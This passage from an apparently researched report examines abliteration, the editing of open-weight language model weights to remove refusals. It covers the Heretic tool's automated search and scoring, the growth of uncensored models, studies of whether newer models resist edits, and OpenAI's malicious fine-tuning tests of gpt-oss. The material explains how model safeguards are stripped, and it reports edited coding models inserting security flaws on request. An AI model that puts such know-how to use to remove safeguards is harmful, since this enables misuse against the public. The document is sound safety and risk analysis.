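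The figures that developers publish about their own models are even less reliable. For one variant, Abliterlitics measured a divergence 89 times the figure on the model card. Most other cards that gave a divergence overstated it, perhaps because the developers had used different test prompts. Abliterlitics also disclosed its own mistakes. Outdated reference data had inflated its divergences about 600-fold, and a formatting fault had lowered its multiple-choice scores by about 25 points. It caught both and reran the tests, but no outside reviewer has checked the final results.

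### Compared with the damage from jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak prompts can also lower the quality of an answer, because they may bury the request in a long story, translate it or split it into pieces, and the model has to solve the problem in that form. The loss is hard to measure because researchers can't easily grade answers to harmful requests as right or wrong. One solution is to train a model to refuse a harmless subject with known answers, then jailbreak it and grade its answers. Young cites a study that used this method, in which jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%.

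The edits have done less damage than that. The large edit to Gemma 4 E4B lowered its GSM8K score by 21 points, or 24% of the original score, while the more careful edits did not measurably lower it. Among the models that Arditi and colleagues edited, Qwen 7B had the clearest loss on mathematics, about 13% of its original score.

These figures aren't fully comparable. The 92% is the worst case, and an attacker could look for a prompt that degrades the answers less. More importantly, edited models were benchmarked on ordinary questions that the original would also have answered, while the jailbreak study graded answers to requests that the model had refused. An edited model could keep its general ability and still do badly on those requests.

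Young cites two studies of edited models. In one, deleting a single direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. Both suggest that compliance rates overstate what an edited model can do, though a model that could never do the task would fail in the same way as one damaged by the edit.

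To compare prompting with weight editing directly, researchers could train a model to refuse mathematics problems that it can solve. They could then get past the refusals with prompts in one copy and a weight edit in another, and compare each copy's accuracy with the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse.

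## Heretic: automated search for a weight edit, and whether newer models resist it

Abliterating a model used to involve making several choices by hand. Labonne, for example, chose Daredevil-8B's refusal direction by reading sample answers. Heretic, a free program that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in late 2025, automates such choices. It edits the model, measures the result, adjusts the edit and repeats. 10a Labs describes the whole workflow as a single terminal command.

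Heretic removed a refusal direction from the weights, as Arditi and colleagues had done in 2024, but it automated the choice of which direction to remove, from which layers, and how strongly. These choices affect one another, and the best combination differs between models, as Labonne had found with Qwen3.

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so Heretic begins with random ones, then uses a standard optimisation method called the tree-structured Parzen estimator. This method sorts the trials so far into a better and a worse group, then proposes new values that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. The user doesn't have to understand the search or how the model works inside.

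Heretic also works on many kinds of model. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) ran it successfully on all 16 models in the study, including one that isn't a transformer. Three other tools succeeded on 11, 9 and 5 of the models, although Young did not try every tool on every model.

Reports differ on how much time and hardware Heretic needs. In the 2025 comparison, a search took between 33 and 109 minutes per model on a data-centre GPU. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*, which relays an investigation by the Financial Times, says removing the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 took less than ten minutes. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says anyone with a $400 laptop can now do this. That is believable for a very small model, but models with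 4 to 7 billion parameters need a good consumer graphics card, and Young used a GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory for models with 22 to 32 billion.

### Scoring an edit

Heretic scores each trial on two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is how many of a fixed set of harmful requests the edited model still refuses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the edited model and the original on harmless requests, which is a proxy for the damage the edit has done.

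KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose both models receive the same harmless request. The original gives each possible next token $i$ the probability $P(i)$, and the edited model gives it $Q(i)$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The logarithm is zero for any token to which both models assign the same probability. Multiplying it by $P(i)$ gives most weight to the tokens that the original model was likely to produce. The sum is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. Heretic calculates this sum for the first token of the answer and averages it over the harmless requests.

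In an invented example of the trade-off, a model can begin its answer with only three tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a search has produced three candidate edits.

| Candidate | Probabilities after the edit | KL divergence | Refusals left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a gentle edit | 0.58, 0.31, 0.11 | 0.001 | 70 |
| B, a moderate edit | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.040 | 15 |
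| C, a heavy edit | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 1.002 | 4 |

For candidate B, the sum is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2) \approx 0.109 + 0 - 0.069 = 0.040$.

None of the three edits is better than another on both scores. A fourth edit with 20 refusals and a divergence of 0.06 would be worse than B on both, so there would be no reason to choose it. The edits that no other candidate beats in this way form a Pareto front, and choosing among them means deciding how much change to accept. B is the choice for someone who sets the limit at a divergence of 0.1. Someone who wants the fewest refusals regardless of damage would choose C, whose answers to harmless requests now usually begin with a token the original model seldom used.

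In a 2025 comparison, Young ran Heretic on eight models and found that the two scores tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.87 between the refusals left and the divergence. Zephyr-7B-beta refused 2 of 100 requests with a divergence of 0.076, while StableLM-2-12B still refused 54 with a divergence of 1.605. Some models were therefore harder to edit on both counts, at least in a single search of each. Zephyr is a doubtful example of an easy one, however, because its makers had removed safety content from the training data, much as Hartford did, and Young doesn't report how often it refused before the edit.

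### The rise in uncensored models after Heretic

10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, not counting the much larger number of repackaged copies. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055.

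Timing alone is weak evidence that Heretic caused the increase, because demand was already growing. The same research shows that developers began building many more applications on uncensored models in mid-2025, months before Heretic came out. The figure of 89 is also an average over nearly two years, which could hide a rise towards the end of that period.

The models' descriptions, which often name the tool, provide better evidence. 10a Labs found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, when they made up 55.5% of the new originals. That puts the November total at about 238, with about 106 not attributed to Heretic. If Heretic had merely replaced older methods, the number not attributed to it should have fallen well below 89. It was slightly higher, so the Heretic models seem to have added to the usual output.

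Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. At that share, the later average of 338 a month would include about 183 Heretic models and 155 others, still far more than the earlier average of 89. Heretic models would then make up roughly three-quarters of the increase. The true share could be higher, because 21% of all the originals had no information about how their makers had uncensored them, and another 17% were identifiable as abliterations but not traceable to a tool.

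A Heretic label also doesn't prove that the model depended on Heretic, since some users would have managed with another tool. But their behaviour suggests that ease mattered. Only 48.7% of Heretic users stopped at one published model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods. One account, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days, which would be unlikely if each model took an afternoon of choosing layers by hand.

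The producer figures are running totals that could only go up, which makes their increase less striking. The rate of new producers is more informative, and works out at about 29 a month before Heretic and 92 a month after. All these counts depend on an AI model's classification of each Hugging Face page, which 10a Labs did not check against human judgements.

Other counts also show rapid growth but offer less evidence of its cause. WXXI News reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cites research by Alice showing that Heretic became more popular on the code-sharing site GitHub from February 2026. That was three months after the jump in 10a Labs' data, so a fairly small group of early users may have caused much of the first surge.

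Weidmann gives higher figures. According to Futurism, he told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. 10a Labs counted only 3,471 originals from all methods combined by early March, so his total probably includes copies, later models, or both. Google, whose Gemma 3 was among the models the newspaper tested, replied that abliteration was a "known technical challenge facing all open models".

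Heretic probably caused a large part of the increase by making each additional model nearly free to produce, but the data cannot show how large a part.

### The claim that newer models are harder to edit

Weidmann has written that older models "can usually be decensored quite easily with standard abliteration", but that removing directions from the latest generation "tends to be woefully inadequate". So he developed another method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which became the default in Heretic 2.0.

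For each weight matrix it edits, ARA records the outputs on harmful and harmless requests. It then calculates a change to the matrix that roughly preserves the outputs for harmless requests and moves those for harmful requests towards them. It doesn't look for a refusal direction, and the change can involve many directions at once, whereas the 2024 edit had rank one. In principle, this would let ARA remove refusals that don't depend on any single direction.

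A newer model might resist the older kind of edit for several reasons. Its developer may have trained it in a way that spreads refusal over more directions or layers, whether or not they intended this as a defence. The cause could also be unrelated to safety. Normalisation can let part of the deleted direction back through, and later layers can sometimes compensate for a part of the network that an edit has disabled.

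Weidmann had his own method to promote, and his evidence was a post on Heretic's development page. Young's November 2026 preprint, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, seems to be the first independent test of the claim. The previous section covered its comparison of refined and plain edits.

### Five older models and their successors

Young took five pairs of models, each with an older release and one that came out 9 to 23 months later. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was a small pair from Qwen. Young used Heretic to edit every model with three direction-based methods: the plain averaged direction, its refined version, and a method that removes several directions found with a self-organising map. Young also edited the small pair with a fourth direction-based method, which looks for the direction in a different representation of the activations. Heretic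 was then used to edit each model with ARA.

Every search had the same number of trials. From each search, Young selected the trial with the fewest refusals among those with a KL divergence of at most 0.1, then tested the resulting model on 972 harmful requests not used in the search. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals and harmful answers, classified each response. If newer models are harder to edit, they should still refuse more of these requests than older models after the same search.

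The table gives the share of the 972 requests that each model refused, with the older model on the left of each arrow. The change in percentage points is in brackets and can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded figures.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% (+10.7) | 6.1% → 40.4% (+34.4) |
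| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% (+4.7) | 26.6% → 0.6% (−26.0) |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% (+36.9) | 13.3% → 10.8% (−2.5) |
| Mistral Small 2409 → Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% (−1.2) | 4.9% → 4.2% (−0.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% (+17.3) | 4.7% → 18.9% (+14.2) |

Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. The change ranged from −1 point for Mistral Small to +37 for OLMo with direction-based edits, and from −26 for Gemma to +34 for the larger Qwen pair with ARA.

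The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account best. The two originals refused about equally often, but the direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer model, while ARA did not. The refined direction-based method left 3.6% of refusals in the older model and 65.0% in the newer one. OLMo models normalise their outputs in the way that lets a deleted direction leak back, but the gap between the two models was still 57 points when Young corrected the refined method for this, so the leak doesn't seem to explain it. A study of a much smaller OLMo model suggests that training on refusals with more varied openings may make a single-direction edit less effective, though Young did not test this.

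In three other pairs, the newer model refused more often before the edit. This matters most for Mistral Small, where the newer model's refusal rate was 18 points higher than its predecessor's before the edit but about the same afterward. The edit therefore removed more refusals from the newer model, which was, if anything, easier to change. In the two Qwen pairs, the difference in refusal rates was about as large before the direction-based edits as after them.

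The average for Gemma includes an outright failure. After Heretic removed the plain averaged direction, Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1% of the requests, slightly more than the original. The search had found no edit that brought refusals on its own test requests below 98% without pushing the divergence past 3, thirty times the limit. ARA reduced the model's refusals to 0.6%, so someone who tried only the averaged direction would have wrongly concluded that Gemma 4 was highly resistant.

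The result for Gemma also depended on which requests were used. Of the 972 requests, 772 came from four public benchmarks and 200 from a collection of requests for malicious code that Young had helped to compile. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 7 points lower on the public benchmarks.

### How much weight the results can bear

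Heretic's search is partly random, so running it twice on the same model can produce quite different edits. Young ran it only once for each combination of model and method in the four main pairs. To measure this variation, Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair. The share of requests refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. With ARA, the newer small model refused 14.2 points more than the older one after the first set of searches, but there was no difference after the second.

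From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of about 9.2 points for a single run. A comparison between two models involves two runs, each with its own random variation, so the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sqrt{9.15^2 + 9.15^2} \approx 12.9$$

A difference must therefore exceed about 26 points to be more than twice this figure, and only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the main pairs did. Averaging three direction-based methods reduces the noise somewhat, but the ARA results come from one run per model.

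Even this calculation assumes that the variation is the same for every model. A model that refuses almost nothing has less room to vary than one that refuses half the time. When Young allowed for that, OLMo's increase under direction-based edits was the only change in the table that still clearly exceeded the noise. It too could be due to chance if the true variation is near the top of the estimated range. The estimate also comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, which may not behave like models several times larger.

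The large increase for ARA on Qwen is especially doubtful. A publicly shared ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B, made by someone else with the same default options, refused 26.4% of the held-out requests, compared with 40.4% for Young's. According to its description, the public model refused none of Heretic's 100 test requests. Young's two attempts at the edit produced models that refused 59 and 63 of them.

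Tests of other public models cast doubt on this apparent resistance. Young tested eight abliterated models that other people had made from the same originals, and four refused less than the study's best version. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the public model refused 0.7% of the requests and the study's best version refused 10.8%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 1.4% and 14.0%. The four public models diverged further from the originals, but their average benchmark scores changed by less than a point. The table shows how many refusals survive a short search with a tight limit on divergence. A more persistent person can remove most of those too and publish the result for others to download.

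The limit on divergence also affects which method looks better. On Heretic's own test requests, relaxing or tightening the limit reversed the comparison between ARA and the direction-based methods in three of the four main pairs. The limit constrained every ARA search but only 15 of the 24 direction-based searches, so a looser limit might have helped ARA more.

Young did not preregister the hypotheses or the analysis, and added several analyses after seeing the results. Young says so in the preprint and labels the added analyses as exploratory. Some of them, such as the comparison with the unedited models, weaken the original hypothesis that newer models would retain more refusals, so there is little sign that Young was looking for favorable results. But the study is not a strict test of that hypothesis.

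No person checked WildGuard's judgements either. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, also made WildGuard, and the training data for both OLMo releases include about 50,000 requests from WildGuard's dataset. This could have distorted the OLMo increase, the study's most solid result. A second judge, made by Alibaba, measured the increase at 32.3 points instead of 36.9, which suggests any distortion was small.

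Finally, the two models in a pair differ in size, design and training data as well as age, and the developers of the newer models may have tuned them on the same public benchmarks that Young used. All the models also answered with their reasoning modes switched off. The study is good evidence against the general claim that newer models resist abliteration, because it found a few clear exceptions, but it can't establish why Olmo 3.1 resisted abliteration better than its predecessor.

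### When a good score is not a good edit

Heretic's user wants a model that gives useful answers to every request and is otherwise unchanged, but the program optimizes two narrower measures. The first is whether the start of each answer contains one of 33 stock markers of refusal. The second is how far the probabilities for the first token have moved from the original model's. An edit can score well on both and still leave a model that gives unhelpful answers or has changed in other ways.

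Looking for stock refusal phrases is fast, which matters when a search has to check thousands of answers. But it can miss a refusal phrased in unusual words, or count an answer that opens with a warning as a refusal.

The second mistake was much more common in Young's 2025 comparison, which checked 900 answers from six edited models. The phrase list counted 72.2% of the answers as non-refusals, while a separate classifier counted 95.7%. Of the about 250 answers that the list flagged as refusals, the classifier labeled only 28 as refusals.

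Removing general words such as "illegal" and "unethical" from the list brought its total to 96.8%, almost the same as the classifier's, but the two still flagged mostly different answers as refusals. The shorter list flagged 29 answers and the classifier 39, with only 11 in common.

A statistic called Cohen's κ (kappa) measures agreement answer by answer. If $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one says "refusal", then

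$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the 2026 study, the phrase list and WildGuard agreed on 91.7% of the unedited models' answers. Chance would have produced 69.8% agreement, so κ was $(0.917 - 0.698)/(1 - 0.698) \approx 0.73$. For the edited models in the main pairs, agreement fell to 71.8% and chance agreement was 52.8%, so κ was 0.40. The two AI judges continued to agree well with each other on the edited models, with a κ of 0.82.

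The likely reason is that an unedited model usually either refuses or helps, while an edited one more often does some of both. These figures cover answers of up to 512 tokens, and in long answers the warnings often come late. Heretic checks only the first 100 tokens. For those tokens, the phrase list and WildGuard gave nearly the same average refusal rate across models, but their rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 points. If WildGuard was right, the list overestimated refusals for some models and underestimated them for others.

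Young had predicted that the phrase list would miss refusals. On average it did not, but it reportedly did for some individual edits. In one unreviewed report that Young cites from Heretic's development page, the phrase list found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while an AI judge found more than 33.

A search makes such errors more harmful because it picks the best score out of many. Suppose that several edits each leave 20 real refusals, and that the phrase list can be off by up to 7 in either direction. The search will choose an edit that scores 13, even though it is no better than the others. For the same reason, results tend to look better on the requests used for the search than on new ones. The drop in κ doesn't prove that this happened, since edited models might be harder to classify regardless of how they were chosen. Young could check by having an AI judge rescore the rejected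 trials to see whether it would have chosen any of them instead.

The phrase list is still a useful guide, since its counts during the search had a rank correlation of 0.77 with WildGuard's results on the held-out requests across the edited models. But relying on it could have led Young to the wrong answer about newer models. By Heretic's own count, ARA left about 20 more refusals per 100 requests in the newer models on average, which would have looked like strong evidence that they resist editing. On the held-out requests, with WildGuard as judge, the overall change for ARA was small.

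Heretic's measure of damage has similar gaps. In the 2025 comparison, Yi-1.5-9B had a divergence of 0.248 and lost 18.8 points on school mathematics problems, while Mistral 7B had a higher divergence, 0.317, and lost almost nothing. Two simpler tools that don't run a search barely changed Yi's score. But Young didn't report how many refusals those tools left, so they may have preserved the model by changing its behaviour less.

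In the 2026 study, the divergence at the first token had no correlation with changes in benchmark scores. A measure that covers the whole answer did better. It takes the original model's answer to a harmless request, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and calculates how much less likely the edited model finds each token:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\ln P(y_t) - \ln Q(y_t)\big]$$

Each probability is conditional on the request and the tokens before $y_t$. Edited models with higher values on this measure tended to lose more on the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.48.

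Even a perfect count of refusals doesn't measure whether the answers are any good. In the main pairs, another classifier labeled 75.1% of the responses that WildGuard did not count as refusals as harmful answers to the request. The rest neither refused nor clearly did what the request asked, though some may have fallen short only because they were cut off at the 512-token limit.

Better judges would help, but they also need checking. In an earlier study that Young cites, agreement with human labels (κ) was 0.61 for WildGuard, 0.37 for phrase matching, and about 0.81 for AI judges trained specifically for the task. Young suggests having people label a random sample of the answers on which the automatic methods disagree, and a smaller sample on which they agree, in case both methods make the same mistake. If about 10% of the disputed labels were wrong, 100 disputed answers per pair of models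 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about six percentage points.

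## gpt-oss: a developer tests its model with the refusals removed

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model would become with its refusals removed, which refusal counts don't show. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company removed the refusals, trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

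Other developers, including Google for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3, had estimated possible harms by reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts. These refusal rates apply only to the released version, which a determined attacker has no reason to leave unmodified.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. Most people who uncensor models spend a tiny fraction of that budget. The test was meant as an upper bound, so if this attacker couldn't make the model dangerous enough to cross OpenAI's threshold, someone running Heretic on a rented GPU presumably couldn't either.

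The team first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. After this training, gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers of 2023 had mostly used a different method, training models to imitate sample answers.

The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in each field. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it reasoned and gave it both public and in-house biology questions. They also built a dataset on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because this was the skill on which the model trailed human experts most in early experiments.

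For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string, often by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. It trained the model mainly on high-school and college challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test.

OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI systems that speed up AI research. The team left it out because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and would remain so after a little more training.

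### The biology results and the High threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a threshold called High. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat, beyond the help they could already get elsewhere.

None of the tests in the study measures that directly. Most use harmless questions that require the same skills, so the study compares the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too. In biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from the closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts.

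The team also asked whether gpt-oss would add much beyond the open models people could already download. They compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss and experts | Altered gpt-oss and o3 | Altered gpt-oss and other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers about biological threats | about 20% | higher | lower | no clear difference |
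| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | lower | one point higher | similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | lower | lower | slightly higher than DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | lower | lower | clearly higher |

The expert scores are hard to match. The 80%, for instance, is based on the most common answer among a group of experts. The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. For its model card, OpenAI tested the release version instead of the near-final one in the paper, and o3 ranked first on that test too.

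SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also tested the altered model. On average it did about as well as o3 on four sets of questions, and scored 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed all the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the extra training.

The results support that conclusion for biology, but a model that roughly matches o3 may not be far below the High threshold. In July 2025, three months after releasing o3, OpenAI treated another closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

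When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it didn't fine-tune them or give them web browsing in its main tests, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. When they refused, it used jailbreak prompts and kept sampling until they answered, which may have lowered the quality of their answers. But the claim that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most tests is based on the released gpt-oss, without browsing. The altered version was generally the most capable open model in the study.

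The result also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study. OpenAI relied on those two models to conclude in the model card that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, so gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step if it had come out a few months earlier.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a more general weakness in such comparisons. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last open one, a series of releases could reach High without any single release appearing to add much risk. They therefore recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

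### Why cybersecurity scores barely moved

Extra training helped much less with cybersecurity. The altered model scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it finished three points below o3. The team also tested whether the models could carry out an operation from start to finish in five simulated networks, and no model completed one unaided.

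Removing refusals couldn't help in these tests because the original gpt-oss had never refused in them. Web browsing also helped little, since the altered model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge and happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon, even though it had already had extensive training in working on long tasks.

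An attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, the team modelled the share of challenges solved within $k$ attempts as

$$1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If $p$ is 5%, 12 independent attempts ($\alpha = 1$) solve 46% of the challenges. With the same $p$ but an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the 12 attempts are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones and solve 16%.

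Fitting this formula to the model's results gave an estimate of 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws on its own computers, but it would be much riskier on someone else's live system, where hundreds of failures could attract attention.

### Willingness and ability

Biology and cybersecurity differed partly in how much the refusals had been hiding. Let $R$ be the share of test tasks that a model refuses and $q$ its average score on the tasks it attempts. If a refusal scores zero, its overall score is

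$$S = (1-R)\,q$$

Removing refusals brings $R$ down to zero, which can raise the score to $q$ at most. Raising $q$ itself requires other changes, such as training, better tools or a more capable model. The released gpt-oss refused almost all the written questions about biological threats and scored about zero, so its score did not show how well it could answer them. In the cybersecurity tests, $R$ was already zero, so removing refusals could not raise the score.

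*Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) is the main evidence for the small gain mentioned earlier, from 0.46 to 0.50 on security tasks. David and Gervais tested three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 30 defensive tasks, such as repairing flawed code, 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse. They removed the refusal direction from the activations while the models ran and left the weights unchanged. They also tried several other changes, including training with low-rank adapters. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over the three models.

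| Change | Security tasks refused | Security score | General score | Unsafe answers to misuse requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Prompt saying the work is authorised | 11% | 0.47 | 0.75 | 7% |
| Random direction removed | 11% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Refusal direction removed | 11% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 9% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 10% |
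| Training on harmless general data | 14% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 30% |
| Training on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 13% |

Removing the refusal direction made the models far more willing to help with misuse but hardly improved their security work, perhaps because the unaltered models had refused only 17% of the security tasks. They scored 0.46, so if refusals scored zero, the formula gives $q = 0.46/0.83 \approx 0.55$, and removing every refusal would have raised the score only to 0.55. Reducing refusals to 11% with the same $q$ would give 0.49, close to the 0.50 that David and Gervais found.

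The gain could also be noise. Removing a random direction reduced refusals of security tasks just as much, and in an earlier pilot on fewer tasks, removing the refusal direction lowered the security score of all three Qwen models. The increase in unsafe answers is large, but it was measured on ten requests per model. The automatic scoring also counted an answer as unsafe if it didn't refuse and contained procedural language, without checking whether the instructions would work.

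Training on 240 examples of security tasks raised the score to 0.87, above the 0.55 that removing refusals could have achieved. Some of that gain probably came from the models learning what kind of answer the scoring rules rewarded. In a small check that ran the repaired code, the trained model passed two of four tasks and the unaltered model passed one. The result still fits OpenAI's decision to train for ability as well as willingness, because a test that only removed refusals would have missed any ability that further training could add.

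Removing refusals can matter much more when a model can already do the task. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to add a common security flaw to safe programs, to create training data for software that detects such flaws. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, refused every request, while the smallest, with 3 billion, almost never refused.

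After abliteration, each of the three models refused at most a few requests. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on where the programs came from, and the 7-billion-parameter model in 89% to 90%. The smallest succeeded in only 25% to 48%. It had rarely refused before, so removing refusals could not help it much.

Two authors checked every program that automatic tools flagged as flawed, so these success rates are more trustworthy than a count of non-refusals. However, almost all of the difference in ability is between the smallest model and the other two, and the study covers only one kind of flaw in one model family.

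People can therefore take too much reassurance from the phrase "willing, not able". After abliteration, the 14-billion-parameter model went from producing no flawed programs to nearly always succeeding. To a user, that is a new capability, even though abliteration doesn't teach a model anything. The same edit also makes more abilities available in a more capable model.

### What the outside reviewers wanted changed

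OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to review its method before the release. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

Some of the changes strengthened the study considerably. OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created the test based on unpublished procedures. The altered model could not have learned those procedures from online text, so its low score on that test is better evidence of a real weakness than its score on published procedures.

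OpenAI gave reasons for declining the three other urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted every test to let the model generate several options and choose the best. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in part and expected little from doing more. In cybersecurity, none of the additional methods it tried had added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common of several answers had not helped either.
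- They also proposed dropping the test on published procedures from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique signal and that larger changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
- The third proposal was to estimate what someone could achieve by using a closed model and turning to an open one whenever the closed model refused. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the exercise would reveal little.

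OpenAI's last answer is correct about the tests but shows a limitation in them. They seldom provoke refusals, whereas an attacker with a real malicious task would meet refusals from a closed model. An uncensored open model might be most useful at the steps the closed model refuses, and the tests can't measure that benefit.

The review was also limited in scope. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve or add to the testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations within those limits, which would have excluded a proposal for several months of further training or a trial with human novices.

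### After the release, and the gap in 2026

OpenAI was right to assume that people would remove the refusals. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, tried older and newer editing methods on the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to Young, Weidmann reported that arbitrary-rank ablation worked better on that model than removing a direction, though nobody has reviewed the result. Such edits correspond to the first step of OpenAI's test, but they aren't evidence that anyone has repeated the costly second step.

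OpenAI measured the worst case with the methods and tools of mid-2025, but the weights remain available as those improve. Wallace and colleagues note that better software for directing the model's work could raise its scores, as could further training on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. OpenAI's upper bound is therefore an estimate for mid-2025, and an attacker in 2026 may be able to get more capability from the same weights.

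Newer open models matter more. Casper and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that lag held for biology, open models would have reached the level of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High, between January and July 2026. These dates are extrapolated from general capability, and the lag may differ between fields. An open model that matches a closed one on benchmarks may also be less reliable at long tasks.

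Determining whether a particular open model has crossed the threshold requires a test like OpenAI's, and ordinary abliteration studies can't replace it. Young's tests of newer models, for example, measured their remaining refusals and general ability, but not how much the edited models could help someone create a biological threat or what specialised training would add.

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their study to guide their own testing of open models before release. They also warned that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer whose model fails such a test can withhold the weights or look for safeguards that still work after someone modifies the weights. Wallace and colleagues expected that continuing to release open models safely would probably require new safeguards of this kind.

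## Training models to keep refusing after their weights are edited

Ordinary safety training rewards the unedited model for refusing. As *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out, this doesn't constrain what the model does after somebody edits it. Since 2024, researchers have tried to add that constraint. Some have made refusals longer, trained models to refuse even when the refusal direction is removed, or planted false directions for an attacker to find. Others have trained models against simulated fine-tuning. These defences did well in their developers' tests, but several did much worse when the test changed.

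### Longer refusals

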